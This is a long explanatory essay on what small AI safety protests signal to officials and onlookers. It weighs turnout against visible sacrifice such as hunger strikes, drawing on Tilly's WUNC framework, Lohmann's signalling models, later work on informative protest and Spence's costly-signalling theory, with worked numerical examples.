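# Numbers versus commitment as signals sent by small AI safety protests

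## What does a protest tell the people who watch it?

AI safety protesters believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and want companies or governments to slow or stop its development. They often gather outside the offices of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems. Their protests are often small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people. A group that can bring thirty people to a company's door can spend the coming months recruiting more, or it can have a few of the thirty make a personal sacrifice, such as refusing food or blocking the entrance until the police arrest them.

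Any effect a protest has comes from what watchers conclude, since neither a large turnout nor visible sacrifice itself stops a company from building anything. A protest is therefore a signal, an observable act from which watchers infer something hidden, such as how many people care. The watchers, or receivers, may be officials, journalists, company employees or passersby. The question is whether visible sacrifice by a few people can make up for a low turnout, or whether a low turnout marks a cause as fringe (the concern of a few people outside normal debate) however much those few are willing to suffer.

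The groups that hold these protests want different things. PauseAI, an international organisation that began in 2023, calls in its charter for a pause on the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards are in place (PauseAI, 2026). In an earlier proposal, it argued that the pause should be global because no country or company will risk its competitive advantage for long while the others carry on (PauseAI, 2024). Stop AI, which describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation, wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, by which it means AI smarter than humans. Stop the AI Race demands that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same (Sloan, 2026). So the receiver who matters most is a government for Stop AI and a handful of executives for Stop the AI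 Race, while PauseAI has addressed both.

The groups also lean towards different answers on whether to show numbers or commitment. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's protests as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency". At a conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Recruiting that support takes time, even when a group grows fast. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British group's protests has doubled about every seven months, and at that pace a protest of thirty people would take almost two years to reach three hundred.

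According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI favours civil disobedience, whereas most people in AI safety have worked with labs, research centres and think tanks, partly out of concern about being taken seriously. But Stop AI also relies on numbers. In a passage UnHerd quotes from its website, the group promises quick success "when a large enough group of people cooperate". A single protest can combine numbers and civil disobedience. More than 100 people gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026, and police arrested four for blocking the entrance, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).

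### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

The best-known account of what protesters show their audience comes from the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), he defines a social movement as one that combines a sustained campaign of claims on some authority, familiar performances such as marches, vigils and petitions, and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which he abbreviates as WUNC.

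His examples of worthiness are a sober demeanour, neat clothing and the presence of clergy, dignitaries or mothers with children. People show unity by wearing matching badges or headbands, marching in ranks, singing and chanting. For numbers he lists headcounts, signatures on petitions, messages from constituents and full streets. People show commitment when they brave bad weather, when the old and the disabled visibly take part, when protesters resist repression, and through what he calls "ostentatious sacrifice". A hunger strike outside an AI company is an example of such sacrifice.

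*Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances* (Tilly, 1993) traces these four displays to arguments in Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s. Ruling classes routinely answered inconvenient demands from people with little power by saying that the complainers were a handful of malcontents, that most of the people they spoke for disagreed with them, that they threatened public order, or that somebody was manipulating them. The displays developed as rebuttals. A large, orderly crowd with a single slogan answers most of those charges without a speech. Thirty people on a pavement can answer the charges of disorder and disagreement, but seeing them doesn't refute the charge that they are a handful of malcontents, and may well confirm it.

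Tilly (2004) deliberately calls these displays "representations". Protesters stage the four qualities, and what they show can differ from the facts. In the conclusion to *How Social Movements Matter*, Tilly (1999) writes that organisers "almost always exaggerate" all four and hide their quarrels. Authorities try to discredit the evidence, which is why organisers and police so often publish different crowd sizes. A sensible observer therefore considers how easily the organisers could have staged a display, and treats thirty matching T-shirts, which are easy to arrange, as weak evidence of unity.

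In the same 1999 essay, Tilly argues that worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment "almost necessarily contradict each other" as they increase. A group that wants more people usually has to compromise on one or more of the others, and he counts suppressing risky tactics among an organiser's ordinary tasks. On this view, the thirty people at the door face a trade-off, because the arrest or fast that displays their commitment may keep the next three hundred at home.

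### How the four combine

Tilly wrote down a rule for combining the elements, and it is a multiplication. In the 1993 essay he describes a "scorecard" on which activists, opponents and observers came to agree, with the public attention due to a movement depending on numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness. As any of the four fell towards zero, the movement lost its standing as a political force. The 1999 essay has the same rule as an equation:

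strength = worthiness × unity × numbers × commitment

If worthiness, unity, numbers or commitment falls to zero, Tilly writes, so does a protest's strength. But he also says in 1993 that "One element could compensate for another", and in 1999 that high values on one element make up for low values on another. He then applies this to small groups. A few activists who show worthiness, unity and commitment by taking a risk or making a sacrifice together "often have as large an impact" as a large number who sign a petition, wear a badge or march on a sunny afternoon. Tilly is comparing sacrifice by a few with easy action by many, and he does not claim that the few can match a large crowd that is also taking risks or making sacrifices.

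To illustrate the rule, suppose a receiver scores each element from 0 to 5. The scores below are invented, and every row has the same sum.

| Event | Worthiness | Unity | Numbers | Commitment | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large march on a sunny afternoon | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Hunger strike by a few people | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 45 | 12 |
| Middling crowd that takes some risks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 | 12 |
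| Large, determined crowd that the receiver thinks disreputable | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

An observer who adds the scores for numbers and commitment would rate the four events equally. If the observer multiplied the scores instead, the march and the hunger strike would still tie, which is Tilly's substitution, but the balanced event would score well above both and the last event would score zero.

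The two rules also have different implications for a small group. Suppose a picket scores 3 for worthiness, 3 for unity, and 1 each for numbers and commitment, giving a product of 9. One more point of either numbers or commitment would double the product, so the group should choose whichever is easier to get. If its members then fast until commitment reaches 5, the product is 45 and further sacrifice can't raise it, but one more point of numbers would double it to 90. Under multiplication, an extra point of commitment adds worthiness × unity × numbers, which is 9 for the hunger strikers in the table and 45 for the large march. Under addition, it adds one point in either case.

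Tilly gives no units, so his rule doesn't settle how a protest of thirty people scores on numbers. If a receiver scores it as a 1, the protesters' sacrifice still counts when the scores are multiplied. If the receiver thinks "nobody came" and scores it as a 0, the product is zero, even if the protesters are on hunger strike. Much of the disagreement over small protests is about which score receivers give, and that depends on the receivers, so it can't be worked out by arithmetic.

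The formula also shouldn't be taken too literally. In *(De)mobilizing Description*, Wouters and Walgrave (2015) point out that Tilly did not think people calculate a score. They quoted his formula, which multiplies the elements, but when they rated television coverage of protests in Brussels, they added their scores instead. Their scales started at one, so no single element could reduce the total to zero. Tilly called his 1993 discussion "long on assertion and short on evidence". *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) later reported experiments with politicians, and *How Tilly's WUNC Works* reported experiments with bystanders.

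These writers' examples of one signal making up for another are less clear-cut than the rule. Wouters and Walgrave mention the man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and suggest that his commitment may have made up for his being alone. But viewers knew that he represented a student movement, and they may have counted the students too.

Tilly's own example, from France in 1991, has the same complication. Benali Kalkan, a Turkish migrant in Bordeaux whom the police had threatened with expulsion, began a hunger strike, and twenty-four other Turks soon joined him. The government soon agreed to postpone all expulsions for three months. But the strikers also had worthiness and numbers on their side. The archbishop of Bordeaux had given them a room and stood inside it as the police broke down the door, while national television filmed. A federation of associations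 helped the strike spread to other cities, and about ten thousand people marched through Paris during the talks. More hunger strikes followed later in 1991 and in 1992, when the movement was already falling apart, and none of them significantly affected policy. This seems to fit a product better than a sum, since the later strikers went hungry too. However, the government had by then made its concession and grown confident enough to break up strikes by force, which may also explain why they failed.

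In the 1993 essay, Tilly also calls "ostentatious self-destruction" the characteristic strategy of small segments within fragmented movements, and says that challengers whose members' commitment is uncertain prefer brief, huge assemblies. An observer who has noticed that groups display whichever strength they have can read a hunger strike as evidence of commitment, but also as a hint that the organisers could not draw a large crowd.

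### Breadth, intensity and accuracy

"Strength" in Tilly's equation combines several things that a receiver might want to know separately. Wouters and Walgrave, writing about elected politicians, list four cues that a protest can provide: how many people care about an issue, which people they are, how much they care, and what exactly their position is. The first is breadth, the share of the population that has the protesters' concern, and the third is intensity. Either can be high while the other is low. Half a country may tell a pollster that AI worries them and never think about it again, while a few hundred people rearrange their lives around it. A politician who wants to win the next election has reason to ask about both, since a concern changes votes only if enough people have it and feel it strongly enough to remember it when they vote.

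The breadth and intensity of support for a protest don't show whether the protesters are right about the world. Majorities have been wrong, and so have people who starved for their beliefs. This matters little for many causes, because the dispute is mainly about what people want. But AI safety protesters make a factual claim, that companies are building something which could kill a great many people. An engineer who walks past the picket on the way to work may have no interest in how the public would vote but a strong interest in whether the protesters know something, so the protesters' identities matter to that engineer. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reported AI researchers among the demonstrators. Their presence is evidence about whether the claim is accurate, which the same number of passers-by would not provide.

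The standard tool for working out how far an observation should move a receiver is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose someone in a room without windows thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is raining, and a colleague comes in with an umbrella. If she carries one on 80 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry days, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the original odds of rain, 1 to 4, by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. If she had come in without an umbrella, the ratio would have been 20 divided by 90, or about 0.22, and the chance of rain would have dropped to about 5 per cent. Seeing a colleague who carries an umbrella every day would give a ratio of 1 and leave the chance of rain at 20 per cent.

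A likelihood ratio compares how probable an event is under two hypotheses, so the same event can be strong evidence on one question and useless on another. Suppose one person fasts for weeks outside an AI company. Hardly anybody would do that over a mild worry, so the ratio for that person's intensity is large. The ratio for breadth may be close to 1, because a country of several hundred million people could easily produce one such faster whether 2% or 50% of them shared the concern. A crowd of thirty may even have a ratio below 1 for breadth, making it evidence against widespread concern, if the receiver would have expected hundreds had the concern been widespread.

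## What can an official infer from turnout?

Thirty people outside an AI company would be a remarkable turnout for an unadvertised protest but a poor one if the organisers had promoted it for months. Who the thirty are also matters, since people who protest every month would have come whatever the news. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann addressed both points in a series of models in the 1990s. Economists have since used similar models to work out when an official can learn nothing from turnout.

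### Who turns up, and why

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, considers a political leader who must choose between two policies. Citizens have private information that bears on the choice, and they differ in how strongly they favour either policy. Each decides whether to take an action that requires some sacrifice, such as giving up a day to demonstrate. The leader then looks at how many people acted, works out what they probably knew, and chooses.

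Free riding is the obvious obstacle. If a protest succeeds, people who stayed at home also get the new policy, so everybody has a reason to leave the protesting to others. Lohmann answers that one person's presence occasionally decides the outcome, and somebody for whom protesting is a small enough burden will act on a small chance of that.

She works through an example in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). Ten people would each gain 1 from a revolt, which succeeds if at least three of them take part. Each has a private cost of taking part, anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. One person's participation is decisive only if exactly two of the other nine join, so she should join if her cost is lower than the probability of that. If everybody uses the same cut-off C, then C is also the chance that any one of them joins, and it has to satisfy

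36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷ = C

where 36 is the number of ways to pick two people out of nine. Three values work: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. At 0.28 the revolt succeeds 57 per cent of the time, at 0.036 it succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, and at 0 nobody ever comes. The ten people have the same wishes and face the same range of costs in all three cases. They differ only in what they expect of one another, so an official who sees an empty square can't conclude that they are content.

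Lohmann offers the example as proof that selfish people with accurate beliefs may still protest, though she grants that crowds of hundreds of thousands are harder to explain this way. She was reviewing a book by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues, who thought that protesters exaggerate their own influence. Opp replied that her assumptions were unrealistic and cited surveys from 1990 in which East German protesters seemed to have overestimated their chances. Lohmann had already objected that the respondents knew by then that they had won. If Opp is right, turnout partly measures optimism, but the effect may be small. In the high-turnout case of Lohmann's example, people who overrate their influence by a tenth join 29.7 per cent of the time instead of 28.2 per cent.

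In the 1993 model, people decide whether to act for different reasons, and only some of those reasons are of use to the leader.

| Citizen | What they do | What the leader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist who wants to push the leader towards a policy | Protests whatever their private information | Nothing |
| Extremist who gains if the leader decides in ignorance | Stays at home | Nothing |
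| Moderate who hardly minds which policy wins | Stays at home, because acting costs more than it is worth | Nothing |
| Moderate who minds enough to act | Protests only if their private information favours it | Something about which policy is better |

An "extremist", in the technical sense used here, is someone whose preference is so strong that no private information would change what they do, so the leader learns nothing from their attendance. She therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the turnout, and changes the policy if her estimate of the active moderates exceeds a critical threshold. This means a protest of thirty moderates could lead her to change the policy even if one of three hundred extremists would not.

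Much information never reaches the official. An activist who has begun to doubt the cause marches anyway. An AI company employee who has seen alarming test results has a reason to keep quiet if a pause would make their shares lose value. Someone else may know something useful but not care enough to give up a Saturday. Lohmann describes such information as trapped in the extremist and apathetic parts of society.

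Her model is more about accuracy than breadth, because citizens' information is about which policy is better. The model suits a question such as whether a local hospital is badly run, where thousands of patients each know a little. It suits AI safety less well, because only a small professional group has private evidence about whether a future system could escape human control. But an official can apply the same reasoning to breadth by asking what turnout among moderates reveals about how many people are worried. The calculations below do this.

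### Thirty people, compared with what?

Lohmann also argues that the political impact of a protest depends on the difference between actual and expected turnout, not on sheer numbers. An official who expected five hundred people and sees two hundred has evidence that the cause has less support than they thought, even though two hundred is a respectable crowd.

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the inference is. Suppose an official expects 50 people at a picket if concern about AI is wide and 20 if it is narrow. Actual counts scatter around the expected figure. The simplest description of that scatter is the Poisson distribution, which fits when many people decide independently and each is unlikely to come. The likelihood ratio in favour of wide concern, for a turnout of n people, is then

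(50 ÷ 20)ⁿ × e^−(50 − 20) = 2.5ⁿ × e^−30

Each extra person multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.5, and it passes 1 at about 33 people. A turnout of 30 gives 0.08, or roughly 12 to 1 against wide concern, even though 30 is 50 per cent more than the official would expect if concern were narrow. A turnout of 36 gives a ratio of about 20 in favour. If she began with a 20 per cent belief that concern was wide, a turnout of 30 would lower it to 2 per cent, while six more people, who could have come in two cars, would raise it to 83 per cent.

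Now suppose she knows the local activists. Twenty regulars come to every protest, and only the number of moderates varies. She expects 10 moderates if concern is wide and 4 if it is narrow. She subtracts the 20 regulars and applies the same formula to the m moderates left, which gives 2.5ᵐ × e^−6. A turnout of 30 means 10 moderates and favours wide concern by about 24 to 1. A turnout of 24 means 4 moderates and favours narrow concern by about 10 to 1. In the previous paragraph, a turnout of 30 was strong evidence of narrow concern. The result reverses partly because she now discounts the regulars, and partly because she expects only 30 people in total, instead of 50, if concern is wide.

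No official has expectations as exact as these. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, remark that turnout at political events seems hard to predict even for professional forecasters. In the first calculation, a crowd of 30 or more would appear only about 2 per cent of the time if concern is narrow, and a crowd of 30 or fewer would appear about 0.2 per cent of the time if concern is wide. An official who sees a number that fits neither hypothesis, such as 30, should suspect that her expected figures were wrong.

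She can account for that suspicion by treating each expected figure as uncertain. The table gives the likelihood ratios for wide concern when the standard deviation of the expected figure is zero, a quarter of its value, or half of it. The uncertain versions use a gamma distribution. In the rows with regulars, the official is still sure that there are exactly 20.

| Turnout | Expected figure exact | Uncertain by a quarter | Uncertain by half |
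|---|---|---|---|
| 30, no regulars | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 36, no regulars | 20 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 24, including 20 regulars | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 30, including 20 regulars | 24 | 10 | 3.8 |

Every ratio moves towards 1. In the case without regulars, an official whose estimate could easily be wrong by half should hardly change her mind whether 30 or 36 people come. Bad weather, a clash with a football match or a good week of publicity could each explain the difference.

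Uncertainty about the number of regulars weakens the inference more. Suppose there are either 15 or 25 of them, with equal probability, so the average is still 20. A turnout of 30 then includes either 15 moderates, which would be very unlikely if concern were narrow, or 5, which would be quite ordinary. When the official averages over the two possibilities, the ratio falls from 24 to about 0.46, so the turnout goes from strong evidence for wide concern to weak evidence against it. The only change is that she no longer knows exactly how many regulars there are, and their presence was never informative.

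An official probably bases her expectation of turnout at an AI safety protest on the last one she heard about. Torrez counted about two dozen people at the Dreamforce rally in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000 at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a march in London on 5 December. An official who expects another thousand will find a picket of thirty feeble. But a rally that a group has spent months promoting is a poor guide to turnout at a weekday picket. The London march also opposed the expansion of data centres on environmental grounds, so some of the marchers may have had little interest in catastrophic risk. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and attention in the US Congress, argues that protests with a focused message are more likely to affect policy, which gives officials a reason not to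 treat all of these crowds as evidence about a single concern.

### How a small protest grows, or fails to

Lohmann's main historical case began with a turnout that would look modest in most European cities but was extraordinary in East Germany in 1989. The regime had crushed a revolt of 500,000 people in 1953, and by Lohmann's account mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years, so the expected turnout on any given day was close to zero. On 4 September 1989 around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays! Badge*, and security agents tore down their banners. By early October there were 10,000 protesters, and the authorities used violence against them for the first time. About 70,000 marched on 9 October despite the danger of massive military intervention, and the evening ended peacefully, according to Chronik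 der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which she divides into five cycles. She reads them as making private knowledge of the regime public. Each citizen knew something of how badly the state behaved but could not tell how typical that experience was. An unexpectedly large crowd suggested that many others had come to the same conclusion, which drew in people who had been less sure, and the next crowd revealed more. Once the knowledge was public, the regime could not survive. The later demonstrations died what she calls "a slow death" because they had little left to reveal.

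She calls this an informational cascade, a term economists use more strictly to mean that people follow those who acted before them regardless of their own information. Suppose two people have joined a protest, each for private reasons. A third has doubts but decides that two people's reasons outweigh hers and joins too, and the fourth and fifth do the same. A crowd of a thousand that formed this way contains only the first two people's information. Lohmann (2000) means nearly the opposite in *Collective Action Cascades*, where she treats the turbulent growth and collapse of movements as a by-product of a powerful way of pooling what people know. For an official, then, a thousand people who decided separately are much better evidence than a thousand who came because the previous march was big.

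The Leipzig figures fit Lohmann's account, but they also fit others. Opp and his colleagues think the Monday gatherings solved a coordination problem, because people who already wanted to protest knew where and when to find each other. Protesting also became safer as Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed Soviet policy, and presumably again once 9 October had passed without a massacre. Less danger should bring a bigger crowd even if nobody has learned anything about the regime, so part of the rise to 300,000 reflects less fear, not a change in belief. Leipzig is also famous because its protests succeeded, and a hundred protests that stayed small would never have attracted a study of this kind.

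Weather allows a cleaner test of whether turnout at a first protest matters. The American Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do political protests matter?*, compared places with good and bad weather that day. Places with better weather had larger rallies, and later had stronger local movements and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. The first day's turnout also affected turnout at later protests. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote.

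Rain in a district is not evidence of what its residents think, so an official who adjusted her expected turnout for the weather would draw the same conclusion from a small wet rally as from a larger dry one. Yet members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. This is encouraging for anybody trying to start a movement, but hard to explain by signalling alone. The members may not have adjusted for the weather, or they may have been responding to a real change in the voters. Madestam and colleagues favour the second explanation. They conclude that the protests influenced people's views as well as revealing views they already held.

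The same process can run downwards. Barberà and Jackson (2026), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, find that talking to the people around them can help or hinder potential rebels, depending partly on their prior beliefs. Somebody who hears that nobody else is going will probably stay at home. A run of small protests also changes what officials expect. For the official in the table whose expected figures could easily be wrong by half, a picket of 20 people gives a likelihood ratio of 0.32, which lowers a 20 per cent belief in wide concern to about 7 per cent. A second picket of 20 lowers it to between 2 and 3 per cent, if chance affects the two turnouts independently. By then she expects about 20 people every time, and she will hardly notice another picket of that size.

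Low expectations help the organisers in one way, because they are easier to beat. If a group has reliably drawn about 20 people, chance alone would bring 30 or more only about once in fifty protests, so an official who suddenly saw 40 could infer that something had changed. Steady growth is less impressive to somebody who has noticed the trend. If attendance had been doubling every seven months, an official who knew this and saw 30 people in January would expect about 60 in August, and would take a second crowd of 30 as a sign that the movement had stalled.

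Research finding that bigger protests win more concessions can't show how much officials learn from turnout. Butcher and Pinckney (2022), in *Friday on My Mind*, point out that people may join a protest because they expect the government to give way, in which case the expected concession increases turnout.

### When turnout carries no information

In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (1994), Lohmann found that when citizens protest before a vote, their actions may add noise and leave voters worse informed than if nobody had acted, which could make collective decisions worse. Later work has identified cases in which no amount of turnout helps.

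Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, shows that if each citizen's private information is too imprecise, an official can learn nothing from a protest, however many informed citizens there are and even if they and the official want nearly the same thing. This is surprising because averaging many weak opinions usually gives a good estimate. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, attribute the problem to an official's inability to commit to a response in advance. Unlike an election, a protest has no fixed rule that determines the result, so the official changes course only when the crowd is large enough to convince her.

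Suppose an official will regulate a technology only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that it is dangerous, while citizens would want regulation at anything over 50 per cent. Each citizen has a private hint that is right 60 per cent of the time. If a citizen's hint points to safety, her decision to protest matters only if it would tip the official into regulating. At that crowd size the official is 90 per cent sure of danger, which is odds of 9 to 1. The citizen's hint multiplies those odds by 40/60, giving 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. That is still above her 50 per cent threshold, so she should protest despite her hint. Everybody else with a reassuring hint reasons the same way, so people protest whatever they know, and the official learns nothing from the crowd and is right to ignore it. This changes only if each hint is right more than 90 per cent of the time, because a reassuring hint then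 outweighs the 9 to 1 odds and its owner stays at home.

Protest by people who share information in groups can be informative even where protest by the same people acting alone would not be. If six friends compare notes and all have reassuring hints, their combined evidence is about 11 to 1 in favour of safety, which is enough to keep them at home even at the tipping point. Battaglini and colleagues tested this in a laboratory and on the online labour market Mechanical Turk. Citizens revealed more through their choices than the theory predicts, but when their interests conflicted sharply with the official's, protests became less informative and the people playing the official paid less attention to them. Letting citizens share information in groups reduced both effects, although in both settings officials paid more attention only when the population was small.

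Probably few real protesters calculate what they would believe at a tipping point, and the experiments suggest that they do so imperfectly. Even if they make no such calculation, an official who thinks they would have come however thin the evidence has no reason to treat their presence as informative.

Ekmekci and Lauermann add two features of real protests to Battaglini's model: people may find taking part burdensome or enjoyable, and an unpredictable number of activists come regardless of the evidence. They measure how informative a protest is by dividing the difference in expected turnout between the two states of the world by the standard deviation of the number of activists. In the example with regulars, expected turnout is 30 in one state and 24 in the other, a difference of 6. If the standard deviation of the number of regulars is about 2, informativeness is about 3, and if it is 6,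 informativeness is 1. Having many regulars doesn't make turnout less informative if their number is steady, as the example of 15 or 25 regulars also showed.

Their model's most troubling result for a small movement is that uninformative turnout can sustain itself. If an official believes that only activists protest, she ignores the turnout. Citizens with real information see this, decide that protesting would be pointless, and stay at home. Only activists then turn up, so her belief is correct. An outcome of this kind always exists in the model, whatever the public thinks. A more informative one may also exist, but it can disappear abruptly if noise increases slightly or people's information gets slightly worse. A cause could therefore be stuck with a fringe turnout despite much wider support, even though neither the official nor the absent sympathisers are making a mistake.

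Whether the informative outcome exists depends on the official's burden of proof, Ekmekci and Lauermann's term for the least evidence that would change her decision. An official who starts at 20 per cent and acts at 50 per cent needs a likelihood ratio of 4. One who starts at 20 per cent and acts at 90 per cent needs 36, so even the favourable reading of thirty people, a ratio of 24, would not be enough for her. If informed citizens know that they cannot meet her burden of proof, they have no reason to come, and she loses evidence that might have brought her closer to acting. Most officials would set a high burden of proof for halting a major industry.

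The burden of protesting sometimes makes turnout more informative. When protesting is almost no burden and the official is much more reluctant than the citizens, people come whatever their information, as in the example of the 60 per cent hints. When it is a burden, people with alarming information will accept a somewhat greater one than people with reassuring information. Those whose burden falls between these two limits come only if their information is alarming, which makes turnout informative again. This is a version of the costly signal, applied to the ordinary burden of turning up rather than to fasting or arrest.

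If the stakes seem high enough to citizens, the time and trouble of protesting deter nobody, and those with weak or reassuring information protest alongside the rest. Ekmekci and Lauermann conclude that highly motivated protesters may lose credibility for this reason. An AI safety protester who thinks that human extinction is at stake has reason to protest even if the probability is 2 per cent, so an official can't infer from her presence whether she thinks it is 2 per cent or 60. The official can learn more from the presence of a software engineer who had never been to a demonstration and would be embarrassed to be seen at one.

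A lack of marches in support of AI companies is also weak evidence that nobody supports them. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that large protests against new motorways and airports are common while protests in favour of them are rare, and their model can produce this pattern even when citizens are free to protest for either side. An official has more evidence when both sides march. Lohmann (1995), in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, found support for the signalling account in demonstrations for and against the Gulf War in San Francisco and Kansas City in early 1991.

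Opponents of a protest seem to understand this without the mathematics. Politicians often allege that demonstrators have been paid, and Ekmekci and Lauermann cite Donald Trump's claim about those who opposed Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. If the claim were true, an official could infer from the crowd only that somebody had money. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Welborn (2026) was similarly suspicious of a small AI protest in September, partly because of the matching shirts, which Tilly would count as a display of unity.

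An official who accepts that charge may still have reason to look further. The economist Eric Rasmusen considers political messages that tell a politician only that the sender badly wants her to change position. Such a message can still work if it leads her to take the issue more seriously and look into it herself. Thirty regulars whose presence is no evidence of public opinion could therefore prompt her to order a briefing on AI risk. Her decision would then depend on the briefing.

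## What does sacrifice show that turnout does not?

Critics can easily allege that a crowd was paid to spend an afternoon outside an office, but that allegation is much harder to make about someone who has not eaten for two weeks. Hardly anyone would do that for money, so observers have reason to think that she means what she says. Her fast is a costly signal, an act that is informative because people without the belief or trait it signals would rarely do it. The idea also has a history in biology. Lai (2021), in *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*, gives the example of a gazelle that sees a cheetah and jumps high in the air instead of running. A slow gazelle that wasted time this way would be too likely to get caught.

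### When a cost carries information

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be good, so the employer looks for something that poor workers would find too much trouble to acquire. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2, and education has no effect on how productive they are. Getting an amount of education y takes money, time and mental strain equivalent to y in wages for the less productive workers, but only y/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

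Reaching y* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't bother if it costs them more than that, so y* has to be above 1. The more productive workers will bother if y*/2 is less than 1, so y* has to be below 2. The employer can tell the groups apart when

1 < y* < 2

If y* is too low, everybody gets the education, and if it is too high, nobody does. The employer learns nothing in either case. Economists call the outcome in between a separating equilibrium, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one where different types of sender choose from different sets of signals. Spence's critical assumption is that education is easier for productive workers. If both groups found it equally hard, they would make the same choice.

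A hunger strike can distinguish believers from frauds even though hunger is presumably as unpleasant for both, because a believer hopes to gain more from the strike and so has more reason to endure it. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* applies this reasoning to economic sanctions, which are wasteful enough that a government with little interest in a dispute would not impose them.

Suppose that watchers take a campaigner seriously after d days without food, and that each day costs any faster 1 unit of suffering. Being taken seriously is worth S to a sincere campaigner and P to a poser, someone who professes the belief without holding it. They act differently when

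P < d < S

If an insincere campaigner would fast for at most 5 days (P = 5) and a sincere one for at most 20 (S = 20), a fast of between 5 and 20 days identifies the sincere campaigner. A 3-day fast doesn't, because both would do it, and neither would fast for 25 days.

Fasting may also bring private rewards. Spence notes that education can give people status, and that such returns have to be added to the wage. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one commenter called the fast an "extreme, costly signal" but suspected that it also served to show loyalty to other AI safety radicals. If admiration from fellow activists is worth 10 to both people in the example, the informative range moves to between 15 and 30 days, so a ten-day fast no longer distinguishes them. If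 it is worth 18 to the poser and nothing to the sincere campaigner, the poser will hold out for 23 days and the sincere campaigner for only 20, so no length of fast identifies the sincere one. Outsiders who don't see the admiration will overestimate how much the faster sacrificed overall.

Cheating narrows the range too. In *When Costs are Benefits* (2014), the sociologist Michael Biggs studies protesters who seek out their own suffering, mostly in the Indian independence and American civil rights movements. He points out that opponents can accuse a hunger striker of eating in secret. If secret meals spared the poser three quarters of the suffering, she could last 20 days as well, and the range would vanish. Protesters who understand this insist on visible and complete hardship. On his march to the sea in 1930, Gandhi scolded followers who had fresh milk brought in by truck. A hostile onlooker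 dismissed the 1965 civil rights march from Selma to Montgomery by saying that the marchers had ridden part of the way.

Any value of y* between 1 and 2 works in Spence's example, and the one that prevails depends on what employers expect. A higher value requires more education from the productive workers but gives the employer no more information. In the fasting example, a 19-day fast would likewise prove no more than a 6-day one. But if watchers have come to expect 19 days, a sincere campaigner who stops after 6 looks like a poser. Martin Luther King had a similar problem in Albany, Georgia, in 1961. He went to jail, told a reporter he expected to spend Christmas there, and left on bond two days later because local leaders had told him the city was offering concessions. The mayor denied it. Louis Lomax, a black reporter from Georgia, imagined local people concluding that their leaders would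 get them into trouble and then run off.

The signal also fails if somebody else pays the fine. When King was later convicted, he chose 45 days in jail over a fine of $178, and the mayor secretly arranged for someone to pay it. Lai worries about sympathisers doing the same thing. A rich supporter could cover the fines of any number of protesters, and their willingness to risk a fine would then mainly show that they had financial backing. Nobody can reimburse a person for weeks of hunger or a year in prison. Authorities can still decline to punish protesters, and Lai notes that suffragettes had to attack and spit at the police to get arrested. A fast doesn't require the authorities to act.

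Biggs contrasts this kind of sacrifice with an ordinary labour strike. Strikers lose wages, but their power comes from what the employer loses, and they would happily let a wealthy socialist replace their pay. A hunger striker could not accept an equivalent offer, because she wants people to see her suffer.

In Spence's model, an employer finds out how productive workers are after hiring them, and can eventually correct a mistaken belief about education. But nobody measures a hunger striker's sincerity after the protest, so a journalist who thinks that hunger strikers are attention-seekers, or that they are all selfless, could go on thinking so for an entire career.

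### What a fast shows about sincerity

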